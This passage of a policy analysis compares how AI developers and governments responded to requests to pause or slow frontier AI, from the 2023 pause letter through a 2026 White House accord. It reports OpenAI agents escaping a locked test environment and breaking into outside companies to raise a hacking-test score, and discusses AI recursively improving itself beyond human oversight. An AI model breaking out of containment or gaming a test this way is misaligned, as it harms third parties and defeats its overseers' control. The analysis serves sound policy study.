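| California, SB 1047 | Yes | Within 72 hours | Yearly | No release or ordinary use | Vetoed in September 2024 |
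| EU Code of Practice | Goes to the AI Office | Yes | Outside evaluators, but no yearly audit | No development, release or use | Voluntary; supports compliance with the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Within 15 days | No | Only if the company's framework requires it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE as passed in 2025 | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | No release or ordinary use | Replaced in March 2026 |
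| New York, RAISE as amended | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | Only if the company's framework requires it | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Within 72 hours | Yearly, from 2028 | Only if the company's framework requires it | Takes effect in January 2027 |

American lawmakers require large developers to set thresholds, assess their models against them and publish what they find, but let the companies decide what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. If so, that standard does not require developers to stop.

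In the EU, companies that signed the Code have accepted both halves, and the Commission can order a model off the market even if its developer did not sign. None of the American laws in the table gives a regulator that power. The pause letter asked for a halt to training that did not depend on a finding of risk. None of these lawmakers proposed such a halt, including those who wrote the two failed bans.

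The strongest resistance to a legal duty to stop came from companies and governors who accepted some version of its aim. OpenAI, Google and Meta had promised in Seoul to hold back models that were too dangerous, and Newsom and Hochul both signed laws to reduce catastrophic risk. They disagreed with the legislators over letting a public official decide that a company had misjudged the risk. Even the disclosure laws are not secure. Cooley reported that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

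## The 2026 requests to slow AI development and the White House accord

AI developers faced new requests to slow down in 2026, many from their own staff. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development later. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to start slowing down immediately. President Donald Trump rejected the idea, and by the end of the month he and six companies had signed an accord on controls and audits that included no promise to stop or slow development.

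### A proposed ban and a forced pause

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported its development. In the Institute's polling, 64 percent of Americans agreed with this position and 5 percent supported the status quo.

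Unlike the pause letter, the statement included a rule for ending the ban. Geoffrey Hinton, who had declined to sign in 2023, signed this time. But the signatories did not say how close to superintelligence a developer could go, or who would decide whether scientists agreed. No government adopted the ban, and the leading developers kept building more capable models.

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a government-imposed pause on AI development, but Congress did not impose one. Such a pause would have met Sundar Pichai's 2023 objection that a pause could not work without governments. But in November 2026 Amodei called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and a government order could address only the objection that a pause was infeasible.

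### Restrictions on finished models

By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was already holding back some models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), it became a gatekeeper for the industry after Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Nolan reports that Anthropic later suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

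These measures restricted access to finished models but did not restrict training. They still weaken the argument that Washington could not make a developer wait. But the administration had few published rules for using this power, and some of its allies opposed a permanent approval system. In June David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", warned that an "FDA for AI" could make the United States lose the AI race with China, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports. Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had proposed such an agency in 2023.

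Also in June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and it warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they worry about it partly because it could leave less and less time for safety work. If the first generation of models took twelve months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, the fourth would take six weeks.

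On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and the AI model host Hugging Face. The agents were trying to raise their score on a test of hacking ability. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, understood the pause to be at least partial.

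Nolan reports that several outside safety experts believed the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to stop development. OpenAI did not confirm this, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and restricted access to it. It took some of the steps its stop condition would have required without accepting that the condition applied, so outsiders could not learn from the episode where the threshold was.

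### What the July letter asked for

On 28 July employees of competing developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

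They wanted halt preparedness, which means building the technical, legal and diplomatic capacity to stop or slow AI development before deciding whether to use it. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. They argued that society might need more time, that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow all frontier AI development.

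This reversed the order in the pause letter, which had put the stop before the preparations. The July signatories also differed in targeting AI that automates AI development, rather than every system more powerful than GPT-4.

The signatories did not say which tools they had in mind. To slow Alder, the hypothetical developer, a government would have to know when Alder starts a large training run and how much of Alder's research its models are doing. It would also need some assurance that Alder's rivals abroad were keeping to the same limit. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wanted to begin with more openness at home about training and how companies use their models internally. His colleague Dean Ball thought an agreement could start with just the United States and China.

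### Who signed, and what the companies said

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatures. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. The last column of the table comes from a count quoted by Mowshowitz, which was made later that day using employee numbers from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Share of all signatures | Share of the company's staff |
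|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not counted |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not counted |

The figure for Google is probably too high, because it is the number of signatures from all of Google divided by the number of staff at Google DeepMind alone. Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed, though many of them may not have seen the letter on its first day. The total number of signatures soon reached 1,224.

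The signatories' seniority is more impressive than their number. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's company, xAI, was conspicuously missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, though neither company had endorsed the pause letter. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to pace AI with White House officials. Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter was not a call to stop.

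OpenAI's endorsement was cautious. The company believed the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The pause letter had quoted OpenAI using the same phrase in 2023, and three years later the company still had not named a condition that outsiders could use to judge when that point had arrived. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement showed the need for such tools.

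### How much the signatories agreed on

Mowshowitz thought the letter was masterfully worded. It separated preparing to act from acting, used "pacing" where earlier campaigns had used "pause", and did not specify how bad the dangers might be. People could therefore sign it without agreeing on whether anyone should slow down, or why.

The signatories disagreed about slowing AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers had to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted governments to be able to order a slowdown or even an indefinite ban at short notice. Another OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, was "not in favor of stopping", and Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

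Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which could mean either models breaking out of today's test environments or future machines replacing humanity. He also saw little use in promising better security and oversight, because he didn't expect either to hold back machines that could keep improving themselves. But he welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time.

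Soares was right about the ambiguity, and Mowshowitz agreed that it was deliberate. The ambiguity matters less in a request to build tools than it would in a request to use them, because a system for monitoring large training runs would be useful both to someone who fears cyberattacks and to someone who fears extinction. But they would want to use it at different times, so the signatures are weak evidence that the signers would support an actual slowdown.

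### Amodei's call to slow down now

On 4 September, lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI laws made a more urgent request. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on developers to work together and wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. The signatories of the July letter had instead asked the government for help because they doubted that companies could do this alone.

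Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thought every leading developer should act as if the attack had been its own failure.

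He was careful to say that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
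2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and wanted governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

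Embedded evaluators could solve the verification problem that followed the pause letter. In 2023, outsiders had to take Altman's word that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but an evaluator inside the company could have checked. At Alder, an embedded evaluator could see a forbidden training run begin. A yearly auditor might learn of it months later, and a tester who receives only finished models might never learn of it.

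However, the evaluators can see only the companies that admit them. If Alder lets them in and a rival does not, they can easily verify that Alder has slowed down but cannot tell how fast the rival is moving. Evaluators also cannot force a company to stop unless someone gives them that power, and Amodei's description of their role does not include it.

He made the first step a firm promise, but the actual slowing would come mainly from the second and third, which depend on other people. So although he wrote that developers must slow down now, Anthropic's immediate commitment was to let outside evaluators watch. This is still a riskier form of acceptance than signing the July letter, because the evaluators may find things that embarrass the company.

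### Support from rivals and rejection by Trump

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported slowing AI development, although only Musk had signed the pause letter. By September 2026, the heads of most leading American developers had publicly accepted that slowing down could be right.

On 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Sacks challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily if they thought it was necessary.

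The challenge was partly fair, since nothing in Amodei's argument prevented Anthropic from training its next model more slowly. But Sacks was in effect offering each company the option of slowing down alone, which the companies had said would not work.

Competition with China was a harder problem for Amodei than for the Future of Life Institute, whose pause could have ended after six months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, which is longer than Sacks's estimate of the entire American lead. A competitor who does not slow down gains a year on American developers whether they stop for twelve months or work at half speed for twenty-four, so pacing development does not avoid the problem.

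Amodei's answer was to combine pacing with export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, and with attempts to reach an agreement with Beijing. He thought a coordinated strategy could preserve the American lead. That is possible if the controls slow Chinese developers about as much as American developers slow themselves, so the plan depends heavily on how well the controls work.

### The antitrust problem

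An agreement among competitors to slow down could also violate US antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then get less or pay more. Alder can delay a model on its own, but if it and its four largest competitors agree to delay theirs, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel, even if every company's motive is safety.

Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, had raised the same problem. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one.

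The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Such an agreement may be difficult to prove from public statements alone, because several executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing to do anything. But the lawsuit, filed within a week of the essay, gave company lawyers a good reason to discourage more specific promises, such as a shared limit on the size of training runs.

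The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered its question about a formal antitrust exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety research, but it would probably do less to reassure companies that wanted to agree on how fast to build their products.

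### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump also signed the accord.

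"Super intelligence" here means AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term in place of "AI". Agencies would now use much the same name in official documents for an ordinary chatbot and for the technology that the signatories of the October 2025 statement wanted to ban.

The text of the agreement, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", takes up a single page. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

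1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
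4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

None of the layers contains a threshold or a duty to stop. Suppose Alder joins the accord and its monitoring shows that a model in training has tried to break into another company's computers. Alder's internal team must make sure someone deals with the problem, an outside evaluator must assess the monitoring, and the board committee must hear about it. Alder can continue the training run throughout. Its directors may decide to pause, but they have not promised that any finding will lead to a pause.

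The companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack other systems, and they set no acceptable level of hacking. On a strict reading, this goes further than the Seoul commitments, and a company that could not prevent hacking by other means would have to stop using the model. But the accord does not assign anyone to decide whether a company has reached that point.

The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The fourth layer could help with this kind of failure, because executives can't as easily withhold information from a board committee that receives reports directly from safety staff and auditors. But the committee can do little if its members share the executives'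 judgement.

### The accord compared with Seoul

All six companies had already joined the Seoul commitments, and the accord did not cancel them. But the companies promised Trump much less about stopping than they had promised the British and South Korean governments, and somewhat more about outside checks.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Each company sets its own | None |
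| If the risk is too high | The company mitigates the risk or stops | The company fixes the problem |
| Outside checks | The company explains "how, if at all," outsiders take part | An independent auditor or evaluator must take part |
| Role of the board | None specified | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| What the public learns | The company publishes a framework and reports on it | No apparent duty to publish findings |
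| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

The accord is closer to the White House commitments of July 2023, which also contained no promise to stop. By 2026 the developers' models had attacked outside companies, and several of the developers' leaders had said publicly that AI development might need to slow down. The administration still asked for no more on stopping than its predecessor had.

Trump told reporters the agreement was "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

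A company that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The Illinois audit law partly guards against this, but the accord's signatories accepted the principle of an independent audit without similar protections.

They did leave room for legislation. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes their view that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they might discuss pacing at those meetings. But the accord contains no antitrust waiver. Even a law that copied all four layers would not specify when a developer must stop.

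Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks, whom Basu describes as an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg said it was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. These descriptions are compatible because signatories can read the text either as the beginning of regulation or as a reason not to regulate.

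The accord also did not provide what the employees had requested in July. They wanted an international effort to build tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole, but the accord concerns how each American company supervises its own models. Good internal monitoring would help control the pace of development, since a government cannot limit capabilities that nobody measures, but it does not let one company or country see what another is doing.

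### From the accord to December

The administration did more to prepare internationally in its dealings with China. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei praised this in a footnote to his second essay.

A hotline could be useful if, for example, a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese computers. American officials could explain that the attack was an accident before Beijing mistook it for an act of war. But neither government could use the hotline to confirm that the other had slowed a training run, because each side would choose what to report. A hotline is a modest start on Amodei's third step, and much easier to agree on than a limit.

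Campaigners kept asking for more. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

Trump, who had called the danger from AI a hoax, softened his tone in November but did not accept a slowdown. Early in the month he said he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His condition about China made him unlikely to support a slowdown that China had not joined.

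The companies also described some slowing of their own. OpenAI, which had recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter safety requirements were delaying releases. Slower releases give testers more time, but they do not necessarily slow capability growth, because a company can keep training new models while it holds back finished ones.

Amodei turned from voluntary steps to legislation in his second essay, also published in November. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that the accord had advocated "similar steps" across the industry. This overstated the similarity, since the accord requires an independent assessment but does not give evaluators the continuing access that an employee has.

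He proposed five principles for a law:

- developers assess the risks of their models
- they test the models and undergo audits
- they admit embedded evaluators
- they observe speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement
- they pace the frontier of AI

The first two resemble duties that state laws and the accord already contained. The last two would go much further, because they would limit how fast a company could improve its models.

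Amodei rejected a pause in the same essay because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI offers great benefits, and because he believed developers could build it safely. The signatories of the October 2025 statement would have wanted broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely before anyone went ahead. Amodei was asking the public to let developers continue based on a judgement that many scientists, including Hinton, did not share.

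The proposed speed limit also makes pacing and pausing harder to tell apart than Amodei suggested. Suppose Alder's newest model can design and train its successor without human help. A rule against full recursive self-improvement would require Alder to stop using the model in that way, however good its other safeguards were. If Alder's researchers could no longer make much progress without the model, obeying the limit would feel to them much like a pause.

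## Why governments and developers accepted the conditional promise more readily

Developers accepted the Seoul commitments mainly because signing required little of them at the time and left each company to judge whether it had to stop. Governments could welcome the promise without passing a law or inspecting anyone. The pause letter probably helped create the political interest that led to the summits, but there is little evidence that it made companies more willing to promise a conditional stop.

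### Twelve requests compared

The last column of the table gives the highest level of acceptance that any developer reached. The six levels are acknowledging a request (1), endorsing it (2), signing it (3), publishing a policy (4), bearing a cost (5) and being bound by law (6).

| Request | What developers or governments would do | Now or on a condition | Who asked | Governments' response | Developers' response | Highest level |
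|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop training above GPT-4 for at least six months | Now | Future of Life Institute | No moratorium | No leading developer stopped; the heads of two smaller ones signed | 2 |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, protect weights, share findings | Now, but no stop | White House | Sponsored them | Fifteen companies signed | 3, but not for stopping |
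| Company policies, 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Condition | METR, then Britain | Britain advised companies to prepare | Anthropic and OpenAI published policies | 4 for stopping, 5 for safeguards |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Stop if risk cannot be kept below a threshold | Condition | Britain and South Korea | Other leaders "noted" them | Twenty companies signed; twelve published frameworks | 4 for stopping, 5 for safeguards |
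| SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, 2024–25 | Hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Condition | State legislators | Governors blocked both bans | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047; Musk supported it | 2 |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | Condition | European Commission | Linked it to the AI Act | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed in full; Meta refused | 3 for development, 6 for the European market |
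| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Now | Future of Life Institute | No ban | Leading developers kept building | None |
| Three state laws, 2025–26 | Publish a framework and follow it | Depends on the framework | State legislators | Passed them | Anthropic endorsed California's | 6, for a company's own rules |
| Sanders's proposal, 2026 | Pause AI development by law | Now | A US senator | Congress imposed no pause | Amodei rejected pausing | None |
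| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Build tools for slowing AI | Prepare now, slow later | Developers' staff | No agreement to build them | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | 2 |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slow down together and admit evaluators | Now | Anthropic's chief executive | Trump rejected it | Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported slowing | 2 for a joint slowdown |
| White House accord, 2026 | Monitor models and undergo audits | Now, but no stop | Trump | Sponsored it | Six companies signed | 3, but not for stopping |

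No leading developer did more than endorse a request to stop or slow down immediately. Companies readily signed promises that never required them to stop. But their responses to conditional requests varied widely, so adding a condition was not enough to get them to agree.

These twelve cases are not independent tests, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear repeatedly, and how they answered one request affected what people asked for next.

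### The expected cost of signing

Agreeing to the pause would certainly have delayed a company by six months, while a company that signed at Seoul might never be delayed at all. The example below uses invented numbers to show how large that difference could be.

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, estimates a 10 percent chance that its next model will reach its threshold. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that the safeguards will be late, in which case Alder must wait eight months for them. Its expected delay is 0.10 × 0.50 × 8 = 0.4 months, or about 12 days, which is one-fifteenth of the six-month pause.

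If Alder can move its threshold, and would do so in three out of four cases where it would otherwise have to stop, the expected delay falls to 0.1 months, or about three days. If Alder would always move the threshold, the promise would not delay it at all.

| Alder's situation | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| It agrees to the immediate pause | 6 months |
| It makes the conditional promise and would keep it | 0.4 months |
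| It would move the threshold three times in four | 0.1 months |
| It would always move the threshold | 0 |
| It would keep the promise, and its model has reached the threshold | 4 months |
| It would keep the promise, and its safeguards are late | 8 months |

The last two rows show why a company might sign sincerely and regret it later. Once Alder's safeguards are late, keeping the promise delays it longer than the six-month pause it refused. The promise also has no end date, but if Alder faces the same odds with each of its next five models, the total expected delay is two months, still far less than the pause.

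Because the expected delay is so small, a signature is weak evidence of what a company will do. Suppose Alder would accept a month's delay in exchange for a good reputation with governments. It should sign if it means to keep the promise, since the expected delay is only 0.4 months, and it should also sign if it would always move the threshold. An outsider who sees only the signature can't tell which of these Alder intends. If Alder had promised to pause at once, outsiders with access to its computing records could have found out within weeks whether it had kept its promise.

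The same reasoning applies to Emad Mostaque's signature on the pause letter, which would have cost Stability AI very little.

Google's behaviour fits the explanation that developers accepted the conditional promise because any stop it required was uncertain and distant. Google declined to pause while it was developing Gemini, but signed at Seoul when it had no immediate reason to expect a stop. The response to SB 1047 counts against this explanation, because Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill even though its ban on risky releases was as uncertain and distant as the promise they had made three months earlier.

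OpenAI's refusal in 2023 is also hard to explain by cost alone, because it had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months.

### Control over the threshold

Under the Seoul commitments, a company decides for itself what it must not do. A summary by the law firm Freshfields describes thresholds at which risks would be "deemed by it", meaning the company, to be intolerable. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a company had misjudged the risk. This is probably the main reason companies that accepted the Seoul promise fought the bill.

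It also helps explain why Altman rejected a pause whose dates someone else would set, even though he expected OpenAI to stop sometimes for its own reasons.

The EU's Code of Practice is the best evidence against this explanation. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed the whole Code, even though signatories must justify their decisions to a regulator that can order a model withdrawn from the European market. But each signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Act would have applied to them even if they had refused to sign. They therefore gave up less control by signing than it might appear.

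### Government sponsors and existing policies

Some companies may have signed at Seoul because governments asked them to. A government can reward companies that cooperate and threaten to legislate if they don't. In July 2023, four months after the pause letter, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made promises to the White House.

But developers have often refused government requests. Three of them opposed the California legislature's bill, and Meta rejected the European Commission's Code. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 letter, which came from employees. The content of a request seems to have mattered more than who made it.

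Nobody knows how developers would respond if a government asked them all to stop training at once, because none of the governments in the table did. The nearest evidence comes from 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, but that was a legal obligation and concerned finished models, not training.

The Seoul commitments were also easier to accept for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which already had similar policies. This cannot explain why the other thirteen original signatories agreed, some of which never published a framework. It also does not explain why OpenAI refused a pause, which would have matched what it was already doing too.

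### Evidence of danger

Unlike the pause letter, the Seoul commitments required a company to stop only after it had found a severe risk. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can accept that promise and expect never to have to stop.

Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had compared the pause to obscurantism and thought it absurdly early to worry about human-level AI. A year later, Meta signed the Seoul commitments, which did not require it to agree that its models were close to being dangerous.

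Events in 2026 also suggest that evidence changes minds. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs seemed "absurd" once one understood the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

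The White House accord counts against this explanation. Six companies signed it after AI agents had already attacked outsiders, yet they promised less about stopping than they had at Seoul. If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle, they should have been willing to promise more.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute objected in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that even careful companies experimented until their models were "manifestly dangerous, and only then" considered a pause. He compared this to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff. The objection is fair if danger arrives suddenly, but weaker where a company acts on early signs, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model had reached the threshold for them.

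### Fear of rivals

Pichai had asked what would happen if Google paused and others carried on. The Seoul signatories had less reason to worry about this, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and a Chinese developer all made the same promise on the same day, and none of them fell behind by signing it.

Anthropic's later conduct suggests that companies had only postponed this worry. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, citing competition as one reason. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version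 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, a subject that the Seoul text does not mention.

This fits the calculation for Alder. A company can ignore its rivals while it expects to lose 12 days, but not when it might lose four or eight months.

Fear of rivals also did not stop developers from endorsing an immediate slowdown. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. They risked little because they spoke together and nobody had yet set a limit. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time.

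Amodei tried to answer the fear. ABC News quotes his argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. That may be true if everyone observes the limit, but it does little to reassure a company that slows down alone.

Control over the threshold for stopping explains more of these cases than any other factor. Companies accepted conditional promises when they could decide for themselves whether to stop, and resisted them when someone else might decide. Cost and rivalry better explain why Anthropic later weakened its promise.

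### What governments had to do

Governments had their own reasons to prefer the conditional promise. A government imposing a pause would have needed a law, a way to find forbidden training runs and an answer for voters who feared losing to China. Britain and South Korea obtained the Seoul commitments by persuading companies to sign, then published the companies' names. The two governments took on no duty to enforce the text, so they would not have to confront a powerful company that broke it.

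Governments did much worse when they had to set the conditions themselves. At the end of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, but the countries never produced any. Doing so would have forced ministers to decide which dangers mattered most and how much risk their own countries' companies could take.

Gavin Newsom's choices in California follow the same pattern. He vetoed a bill that would have let the state challenge a company's judgement of risk. A year later he signed one that made companies follow their own rules, which left officials with fewer difficult decisions.

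### Problems with the comparison

In the fourteen months between the pause letter and the Seoul commitments, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction, Britain and the United States set up safety institutes, and three companies wrote detailed policies. Perhaps developers would have refused the Seoul promise too if someone had proposed it in March 2023.

Timing may explain part of why governments and developers accepted the conditional promise more readily than the request for an immediate stop, but probably not most of it. OpenAI's Sam Altman was already describing a conditional stop to the Senate in May 2023, and requests for an immediate stop kept failing after 2024.

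The Future of Life Institute addressed its letter openly to every laboratory, so each developer that kept training counts as a refusal. Britain and South Korea announced only the companies that agreed to the Seoul promise. According to Singer, the drafters had approached other Chinese companies that did not sign, but no official list records their refusals. The sixteen signatures may therefore make the promise look more popular than it was.

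A fair test would have one sponsor put a demanding request and an easy one to the same companies at the same time. Amodei's September essay came close. He asked his rivals to admit outside evaluators and to slow down together. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, ABC News reports. The companies agreed in principle to slow down but set no limit. This supports the view that how much a request demands matters even when its sponsor stays the same, although the joint limit also raised antitrust problems that the evaluators did not.

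### Whether the letter made the promise possible

If the pause letter led to the Seoul commitments, calling the letter a failure and the commitments a success is misleading. The letter's organisers thought it had achieved a great deal. Max Tegmark told Albergotti that he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting a conversation, and mentioned hearings in the Senate. Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute also listed emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. By the first anniversary, Aguirre could add Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the EU's AI Act.

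All of these events came after the letter, but that does not show that the letter caused them. Senator Gary Peters had held a hearing on AI before the letter became news, and the European Union had been working on the AI Act for years. The organisers had an interest in claiming influence, but their account is more believable because they admitted that their main request had failed.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, published about six months after the letter, concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. It credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Aguirre told Axios that the coming British summit was now the best bet for "slowing down" AI, so he had already moved away from the original demand.

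Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter "hurts the cause" because its authors had lost credibility with AI developers. But his company joined the White House commitments in July 2023 and later signed the Seoul commitments. Developers' views of the letter did not stop them from making promises to governments.

The clearest written link to later policy comes from twelve Members of the European Parliament who answered the letter in April 2023. They mentioned it by name and called for a global summit on very powerful AI. Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech* reports that one of them, Dragoș Tudorache, thought the demand for a pause too alarmist but still treated the letter as a political signal. Rishi Sunak hosted a summit less than seven months later, but the members had addressed their call to Ursula von der Leyen and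 Joe Biden. Their statement shows that the letter encouraged some politicians to ask for a summit, but it doesn't show that the letter persuaded Britain to hold one.

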